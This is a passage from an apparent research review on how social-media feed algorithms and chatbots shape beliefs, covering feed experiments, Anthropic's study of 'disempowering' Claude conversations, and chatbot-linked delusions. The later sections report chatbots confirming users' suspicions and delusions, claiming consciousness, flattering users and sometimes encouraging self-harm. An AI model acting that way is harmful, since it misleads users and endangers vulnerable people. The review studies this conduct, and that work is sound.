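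On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 69% more content from untrustworthy sources (normally 2.6% of the feed), 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content. People spent about a fifth less time on the platform. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports similar results from the third experiment, in which 23,377 users saw fewer like-minded posts. None of the eight measures changed, including hostility and belief in false claims.

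Removing reshares left participants knowing less about the news. It cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, but it also cut political news by more than half, including reliable reporting.

The researchers suggested several reasons why attitudes didn't move: three months may be too short, Facebook and Instagram are only two of people's sources of information, and opinions are hard to change during a heated campaign. Iyer notes that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

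Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found a problem with the experiment's comparison of the two feeds, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. In a separate Facebook dataset, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The emergency changes may therefore account for much of the gap measured in the experiment, where the ranked feed showed 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

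This weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It is less clear whether it affects the findings on attitudes. With the usual ranking, the two feeds would probably have contained more similar amounts of untrustworthy news, which gives no reason to expect a bigger difference in beliefs. But outsiders don't know what most of the 63 changes did or when Meta made them.

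### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most participants in the Meta studies had probably used ranked feeds for years before the researchers switched them off. If a feed has its main effect early on, removing it later may produce no measurable change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off.

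In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab, where an algorithm added and reordered posts, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Working without X's cooperation, researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the tabs, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and return for a second survey. Of the 4,965 who returned, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one.

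Each comparison is between people who had to switch feeds and people who started on the same feed but did not have to switch. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political views, positive numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
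| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except the last, while turning it off had no significant effect on any. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small but visible in the raw answers. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 41% of those moved to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. About 25% of those who moved thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed.

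To see how the algorithm changed the feed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each tab. News organisations wrote 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed (27% versus 22%), as was the conservative share of political posts (34% versus 31%). Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

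Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off by the accounts people follow. Suppose Mara switches the algorithm on, sees a diet coach she had never heard of and follows him. When she switches it off again, she still sees his posts, because the chronological feed shows everyone she follows. In the experiment, people who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed. This could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes.

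The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. About 12% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed, a difference of roughly ten people. The researchers also did not turn the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. The claim that its influence lasts is based on combining the results of two groups, and the people whose opinions changed were still on the algorithmic feed when they answered the final survey.

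Those 1,206 people were also unusual in that only 24% of participants had switched away from the algorithm, which is X's default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the groups to resemble each other on such traits left the results much the same. The researchers concede, however, that people who want more control over what they read might both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the algorithm. The comparison that tested turning the algorithm off included three times as many people, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of an effect there.

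The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The shift may not occur on other platforms, or on X at other times.

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues move faster than party loyalties, which might take far longer than seven weeks to change. The opinion index combines preferences, such as putting immigration before health care, with judgments such as whether an investigation is politically motivated, which depend partly on beliefs about what the prosecutors did. The survey didn't measure factual knowledge, so the shift could reflect new information, missing information or different values.

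It is also unclear whether participants would accept the change as their own. They followed accounts voluntarily, and following an account is a small act of approval. But they chose from what the algorithm had shown them, much as people with a biased writing assistant chose from its suggestions.

### Adding and removing hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes thousands of posts at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied people's exposure to one kind of post. Their browser extension reordered people's "For you" feeds on X as the pages loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased judgement of political facts. The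 extension targeted posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes.

The ten-day experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For the first three days, the extension left every feed unchanged. It then pushed the hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

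The researchers estimate that hostility between American parties takes about three years to change by that much. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The two effects are also surprisingly similar in size. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more, so if every post had the same effect, the first group should have changed about four times as much. Perhaps a few additional hostile posts have a disproportionately large effect, or the similarity is partly chance.

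People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and people who saw more reported more of both. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so most would fail the test of awareness even though they had installed the extension themselves.

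This experiment shows that hostile posts can change how people feel about their opponents, but not how much X's own ranking changes those feelings. Milli and colleagues found that users tended to feel worse about the other side after reading a post selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking than after reading one from the chronological feed. They asked users immediately after each post, so they couldn't tell whether the feeling lasted.

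### Random posts for two million users in India

Even a chronological feed reflects the user's taste, since the user chose whom to follow. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, removed that influence too with a random feed. She worked with a TikTok-like short-video platform in India with about 200 million users, which she calls TipTop to conceal its name. Two million randomly chosen users received posts picked at random, and six million others kept their personalised feeds.

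Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a Google classifier rated as abusive, to identify attacks on India's Muslim minority. People shown random posts viewed 27% fewer toxic posts in a month and spent 35% less time on the platform. The shorter time explains part of the drop in toxic posts, because people who leave early see less of everything. Users with personalised feeds viewed 247 posts on average, 19 of them toxic, while users with the random feed viewed about 212, 14 of them toxic. The toxic share therefore fell from about 7.7% to about 6.5%, which is proportionally less than the 27% drop in the number viewed.

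The averages also combine opposite effects. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, the random feed cut the number they saw from 38 a month to about 19. Among those who had seen the fewest, it raised the number from 10 to 13, so personalisation had been protecting them from some toxic posts.

Sharing changed less than viewing. Users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen it, and this increase came mainly from the heaviest viewers. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, those heavy viewers reported spending more time on other apps. The survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of about five percentage points.

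Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine their behaviour. For example, a man might send his friends four abusive videos a month however many he is shown. If he sees 19 instead of 38, the proportion he shares doubles from about one in ten to about one in five, although his taste hasn't changed.

But this pattern shows only that a month of random posts didn't remove the taste, not where the taste came from. Years of personalised videos might have built it up, and he would still behave the same way during the experiment. Kalra's mathematical model can't show where the taste came from either, because it assumes that each user has fixed preferences. She uses the model to estimate that a 1% reduction in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of them by only 0.16%. This estimate is useful for predicting how a new rule would affect current users, but it can't be evidence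 that feeds leave preferences unchanged.

### When the feed has changed but the user may not have

People may keep behaving differently after an experiment because their feed has changed, even if what they want has not. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an example on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

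The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The group eligible for the reminders used the app 15% more at night during the campaign. Eight weeks after it ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It had rarely shown them celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would watch any. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system adjusted its recommendations. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the feed became better at matching them.

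Several results support this explanation. After the campaign, the platform recommended more videos about games, anime and other subjects popular with people who watched celebrity videos, and fewer about books, farming and cars. The closer a subject was to celebrity entertainment, the more its share tended to rise. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same. If the celebrities had made people fonder of the platform, live stream use would probably have risen too.

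The shifts in subject were tiny, however, with games rising from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations. Only 18% of the eligible group received a reminder, so if the reminders caused the whole increase, they nearly doubled night use among the people who saw one because of the campaign. An effect that large is hard to attribute to slightly more gaming videos. The researchers suggest that the system also became better at choosing videos within each subject. This would explain why people became more likely to watch its recommendations in almost every category, but a change in the people themselves would also explain it, and the researchers can't fully rule that out.

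To see why viewing records leave this open, suppose Mara finishes twice as many diet clips in July as in January. In either of these two histories, she sees 100 clips in each month:

| | Diet clips shown | Share she finishes | Diet clips finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| July, if the feed changed | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| July, if her taste changed | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Counting the clips she was shown doesn't solve the problem if the feed has also learned to pick diet clips with better jokes or shorter introductions, because she may finish 80% of them without caring more about dieting. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show her the same clips in both months or ask her to choose something outside the app.

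The same doubt applies to the finding that people kept using their phones less after economists stopped paying them to. Someone who opens Instagram less often gives it less new behaviour to learn from, so use may have stayed low partly because the feed became slightly duller, and not only because the habit weakened.

### Separating visibility from taste on Netflix

Viewing records also mix what people like with what a platform made visible. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the two using records from two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 films and series. In their model, a title's appeal to a user depends on the user's taste, inferred from past viewing, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. To estimate the bonus, they assume that Netflix's choice of titles to recommend is effectively random once the model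 accounts for the information the recommendation system uses.

The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

They then compared two chances of watching a title: that of a user to whom Netflix recommends it and that of an average user to whom it doesn't. They split the difference into three parts:

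- **Selection (51.3%)**: Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them.
- **Exposure (6.8%)**: a recommendation would make any average user more likely to watch.
- **Targeting (41.9%)**: a recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix picks than on an average user.

Suppose an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching a certain documentary on a given day. The study found that a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance, here to 0.3%. With the percentages above, the users Netflix recommends it to would have a 1.6% chance without the recommendation and a 3.0% chance with it. Attributing the whole difference between 0.1% and 3.0% to the recommendation would overstate its effect by about a factor of two, while treating the 3.0% as a measure of taste alone would ignore the 1.4 percentage points that the recommendation adds.

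The analysis separates visibility from a user's current taste, but it doesn't show how the user acquired that taste. If months of recommendations had given Mara a taste for food documentaries, the model would infer it from her viewing history and count it under selection. Zielnicki and colleagues say they wanted to model how preferences develop over time rather than determine whether past choices caused them. The selection figure can therefore include viewing that Netflix's earlier recommendations influenced.

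### Whether the results conflict

Switching people from a personalised feed they already used to a chronological one on Facebook, Instagram and X, or to a random one in India, did not detectably change their political attitudes. The clear shift came from moving X users from a chronological feed to a personalised one. Both results can be true if a feed's influence builds up in people's opinions or in the accounts they follow and doesn't disappear within a few weeks or months. But the only evidence that this influence builds up comes from X's 1,206 chronological users, so repeating that experiment on another platform, preferably with new users, would be more useful than another experiment that turns a personalised feed off.

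The platforms also carry very different amounts of political content. It made up about 13.5% of what participants in the Meta studies saw on Facebook. On X, it made up 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw, after the team excluded people whose feeds had almost none, and about half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected. The teams defined politics differently, but a ranking change on X affects more political reading than the same change on Facebook.

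The findings on hostility between parties are harder to reconcile. Piccardi and colleagues changed it within ten days. Turning on X's algorithm for seven weeks did not, and neither did cutting like-minded posts on Facebook. Piccardi's team selected the most hostile posts, while the other interventions changed many kinds of post. The X study also combined hostility with party loyalty in its main measure, which could have hidden a small change in hostility alone. A survey the day after an experiment may also detect an effect that fades within a month. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, or the smallest study may have overestimated its effect.

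The studies also measured different outcomes. The Chinese and Netflix studies measured viewing, Kalra measured viewing, sharing and attitudes, and the others relied mainly on surveys of political opinion. None of them later offered people with different feeds the same unfamiliar items to see whether they wanted different things. Mara's desire for a strict diet could have grown without any of these measures detecting it, and her viewing could have changed even if that desire had not grown.

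All these experiments also left most users' feeds alone. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the resulting error:

bias = effect measured in the experiment − effect if everyone received the change

They work at the gaming company Roblox and give the example of a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise content. Tests on some users showed no significant benefit, but the numbers improved after the launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it.

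Political posts could work the same way. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and chronological feeds would then contain more of them too. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta study of chronological feeds couldn't measure this, since both groups were reading posts by people who wrote for the ranked feed. Creators' incentives didn't change in Kalra's experiment either, which she regards as an advantage because it let her isolate how viewers respond. But it also means her experiment can't show what people would make, watch or come to want if the whole platform switched to random feeds.

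## Evidence from real chatbot conversations

Most of the experiments on chatbots consisted of one paid conversation about a subject the researchers chose. Transcripts of ordinary use show what people ask when nobody is paying them, including whether their partner loves them and whether the neighbours are spying on them. But nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot at random, so the transcripts can't show what they would have believed or done without the chatbot.

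*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide a person in many situations, rather than passing likes.

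Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort his beliefs by leading him to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Even if he knows about the species, it might distort his value judgement by pressuring him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or he might know the facts and still care about the forest, but ask a chatbot to write his public comment because he is short of time. If the comment doesn't express his position, his action is out of line with his values.

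The first two errors could also lead him to protect a forest he would otherwise have given up, so the definition doesn't depend on which decision is right. It also doesn't cover every change that technology brings. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she can still see the world accurately and act on what she cares about.

The second measure assumes that the person already has values the conversation could distort. If he had never thought about forests, the conversation may have helped form his view, and the definition is of little use in judging whether it did this well.

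### From potential harm to actual harm

A transcript rarely shows what someone valued before the conversation or did after it. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that make it possible. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where there is potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly, because the doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it.

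A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. For values, it was severe if the user systematically handed moral judgements to the chatbot, and for actions, if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written.

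The table shows the share of all conversations in each category. The severe rates for values and actions come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| | Beliefs | Values | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | about 0.5% | about 0.5% | about 0.9% |
| Severe potential | 0.076% | about 0.048% | about 0.017% |
| Signs of actual distortion | 0.048% | none found | 0.018% |

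The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software, which made up about 40% of use. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

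The chatbot often confirmed suspicions that users brought to it, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN", but it seldom invented a false story itself. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which the chatbot had no way of knowing. In most of these conversations, the claims grew more elaborate over time. Requests for moral verdicts and ready-made messages were steadier, with users coming back at each new decision.

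In one group of about fifty conversations with signs of actual distortion, people had come to believe in conspiracies or secret admirers, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most said they still believed. In another group of about fifty, people had sent messages that Claude wrote or helped them write, often to partners or former partners, and many regretted it immediately, typically with remarks like "It wasn't me."

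Anthropic stresses that users took an active part in these exchanges by asking for verdicts and scripts, which they usually accepted. Most cases were therefore probably not deliberate manipulation. The results may still have been inauthentic, because people can ask for advice without agreeing to adopt the adviser's values.

### Why distorted values would leave no trace

The researchers found no actual distortion of values, but they warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred, because their method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation.

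Unlike a false belief, a change in values can't be checked against the world. To detect one, an observer would have to compare the values a person expresses now with those she held before, and the transcript usually doesn't include the earlier ones.

Suppose Mara asks Claude whether her sister is "toxic" for bringing cake to family dinners. Claude says yes, and that Mara should put her own boundaries first. Mara will probably thank it and agree whether she has always thought so or used to put her family first until the conversation changed her mind, so the transcript could be identical in both cases.

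Users would regret a change in their values only if they kept enough of their old values to object to it. The method can therefore detect a partial change more easily than a complete one. Someone like Beth in Mele's thought experiment, whose manipulators replaced her values so thoroughly that the new ones were coherent, would give Claude a thumbs-up rating.

Regret is also an uncertain sign that an action was inauthentic. Many of the messages people regretted had ended in rejection or a blocked number. If Mara sends a former boyfriend a message written by a chatbot and he blocks her, she may say that the message wasn't really her. If he had come back, she might have remembered the same words as her own. Some of the 0.018% may therefore reflect bad results rather than inauthentic actions. But many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues regard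 their figures for actual distortion as probable lower bounds.

Detecting changes in people's values would require measurements from outside the conversation. Researchers could ask people what they care about before they start using a chatbot, randomly vary how readily it gives moral verdicts, and ask again months later.

### How precise the numbers are

To test the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven four-step scales, the three for distortion and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a program that always answered "mild" would also be within one step whenever the person chose none, mild or moderate. A one-step error between mild and moderate also changes whether a conversation counts towards the 8% for relationships.

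Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to classifier errors. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly gave that label to one conversation in 2,000, 750 of those cases, about two-thirds, would be false. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. In a separate test, the first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The study's confidence intervals account only for sampling error, and its researchers say their rates are not precise estimates.

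The paper also reports an error in one of its scales for risk factors. The scale was meant to find users who treated Claude as a master or guru, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

Claude's users may differ from those of other chatbots, and the models behave differently. About 60% of the conversations involved one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers have published their classification instructions, so other companies could repeat the work on their own transcripts, which outsiders can't see.

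Rating each conversation separately also misses effects that build up over months. Mara might ask about her diet in forty short chats that each look harmless, and end up with a belief that no single chat would have given her.

The study has no human baseline either. Friends also call each other's partners toxic and tell each other what to text, sometimes with great confidence. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models endorse people's behaviour more readily than other people do, which suggests that a chatbot might do worse than a friend. But Sharma and colleagues did not rate advice from friends, therapists or newspaper columnists on their scale, so we can't tell from their 8% whether moving a conversation from a friend to a chatbot increases the risk.

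### What users approve of

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief were also rated thumbs up more often than average, but those with signs of distorted actions were rated thumbs up much less often.

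The low ratings for distorted actions are partly due to the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressed regret, and people who regret an action are unlikely to press thumbs up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. People who don't know they are wrong have no reason to complain, so a company can't detect this kind of harm from approval ratings.

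The researchers also report a low approval rate for actual distortion of values. This figure deserves little weight because the main sample contained no such cases and they had no clear example to test that part of the classifier on.

None of this shows that users would choose distortion over accuracy, because they rated whole conversations and never saw the replies they might have received instead. Someone who asks for a message to send her boyfriend, for example, may be grateful simply because she got one.

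In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. People also began to discuss riskier subjects more, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too. The increase roughly coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, although it happened over several months rather than all at once on the release date.

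Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or the mix of feedback may have changed, because a more capable model gives people fewer simple failures to report, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback. Anthropic says sycophantic behaviour has declined with each generation of its models. If so, a simple increase in flattery doesn't explain the trend, and changes in who gives feedback or what people ask become more plausible explanations.

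The approval ratings raise the question of what training rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the chatbot to decide a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best answer from increasingly large sets of these, which imitates increasingly strong training.

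The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the sets grew. It should have risen if the preference model favoured such answers and fallen if it opposed them. The preference model was thus less biased towards them than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not make them rarer. The test has limits, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, sometimes judging the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

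### Chatbots and delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Journalists have since popularised the term "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that the term is a description and not an established diagnosis.

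*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the widely reported case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. By the time the paper was written, a support group called the Human Line Project had collected almost 300 accounts of such episodes.

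*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete logs that 19 people or their families were willing to share, many of them through that group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time.

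The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but that category is broad. It includes restating what the user has just said to show understanding, as a good listener does, and 36.3% of the chatbots' messages did this. The figures for grand importance and claims of consciousness are therefore more worrying than the total.

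Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affectionate replies may keep people talking. Alternatively, people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and declare their love, in which case the affection wouldn't explain the length.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. In response to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Even a low failure rate matters when people may harm themselves, whatever first led them to talk to a chatbot about their distress.

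Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and kept only logs with signs of delusion. Their results describe bad cases, but can't show how common such cases are or whether the same chatbot behaviors are rarer in conversations that go well.

Medical records give a better idea of how often chatbot use may harm patients. Østergaard's group screened the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots. The group identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions.

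Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%. Chatbots rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms.

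Both searches could find only cases in which a clinician had written about a chatbot. Many clinicians may not have asked, especially in the early years, so the true numbers are probably higher. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 0.076% from Claude, which is a share of conversations. One person in a spiral might produce hundreds of conversations, as Moore's participants did.

Companies could count such users more directly, but their published categories are broad. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients in Germany, cites OpenAI data in which more than a million ChatGPT users showed signs of severe mental distress. Severe distress includes much more than psychosis. Readers also can't tell from the figure whether ChatGPT made these people worse, made them better or was only where they wrote about their distress.

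### Separating cause from coincidence

So many people use chatbots that some will become psychotic while using them even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year regardless of what they do online. Among 100 million chatbot users, there would be 20,000 new cases a year, and many of those people would discuss their new beliefs with a chatbot.

The technology of the day also shapes the content of delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that in earlier decades patients believed that radio or television was sending them messages. Besides the 28 patients whose psychosis involved chatbot use, the Vanderbilt records include another 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. A delusion about a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot caused it.

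The order of events is more informative. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment, so the chatbot can't have caused the illness, though it may have made it harder to treat. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a manic episode brought on by drugs, and includes extracts from his chat. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted his doctors. Torres's case is also hard to interpret because he used ketamine, which can itself produce feelings of unreality.

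Making an illness worse is also a causal effect, and it may be the effect that matters most to a patient. If a man would have accepted treatment in March but a chatbot persuaded him to wait until June, it harmed him even though he was already ill. Most of the clinical evidence concerns the weaker claim that chatbots worsen existing illness, which is more plausible than the claim that they cause it. In controlled experiments, agreeable chatbots made ordinary users more certain of their views within minutes. It would be surprising if they had no such effect on people with delusions, though the experiments did not test people with psychosis.

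In the Vanderbilt data, 61% of patients whose psychosis involved chatbot use were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Chatbots might be bringing on first episodes, but this difference doesn't show that they are. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning may be "hungry for answers" and ask a chatbot to explain what is happening to them.

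Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the months in the study, so an even spread would have put around 16 cases in it. The excess might come from the model, from the growing number of chatbot users, or from clinicians who had read about AI psychosis and started asking about it.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show, across many patients, whether symptoms or heavy use came first. Researchers couldn't ethically assign vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot, but a company could introduce a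 new safeguard for a random half of its users and compare how many in each half later show signs of delusion.

### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Chandra and colleagues tested whether only ill or careless people could end up with a badly false belief this way. They simulated a user who weighs evidence by Bayes' rule. In each round, she gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot looks at some new evidence and tells her about one piece of it, and she updates her belief.

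In a hypothetical example, Mara wants to know whether her diet improves her health, but it doesn't. With the paper's numbers, each new study of the diet has a 3/5 chance of being favourable if the diet works and a 2/5 chance if it doesn't. Mara starts out 50% confident that it works and, to keep the example simple, always says that she thinks it does. Before each reply, the chatbot finds two new studies and truthfully describes one of them.

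An impartial chatbot picks the study at random. A favourable study is 1.5 times as likely if the diet works, so hearing one multiplies Mara's odds by 1.5, and hearing an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. On average, 25 replies will give her about 10 favourable studies and 15 unfavourable ones. Her odds fall to 1.5^(10 − 15), or 0.13, so she believes the diet has a 12% chance of working.

A sycophantic chatbot describes a favourable study whenever it has one. It describes an unfavourable study only if both are unfavourable, which happens 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of the time. Mara now hears about 16 favourable studies and 9 unfavourable ones. If she assumes that the chatbot picks at random, her odds rise to 1.5^(16 − 9), or about 17 to 1, and she becomes 94% sure of something false.

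If she knew how the chatbot chose, she would interpret the same replies differently. A favourable reply would mean only that at least one of two studies was favourable, which has a probability of 0.84 if the diet works and 0.64 if it doesn't. An unfavourable reply would mean that both were unfavourable, with probabilities of 0.16 and 0.36. Her odds would then be:

(0.84 / 0.64)^16 × (0.16 / 0.36)^9 ≈ 0.05

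| How the chatbot picks a study | How Mara thinks it picks | Favourable studies in 25 replies | Her final belief that the diet works |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 10 | 12% |
| Favourable if possible | At random | 16 | 94% |
| Favourable if possible | Favourable if possible | 16 | 5% |

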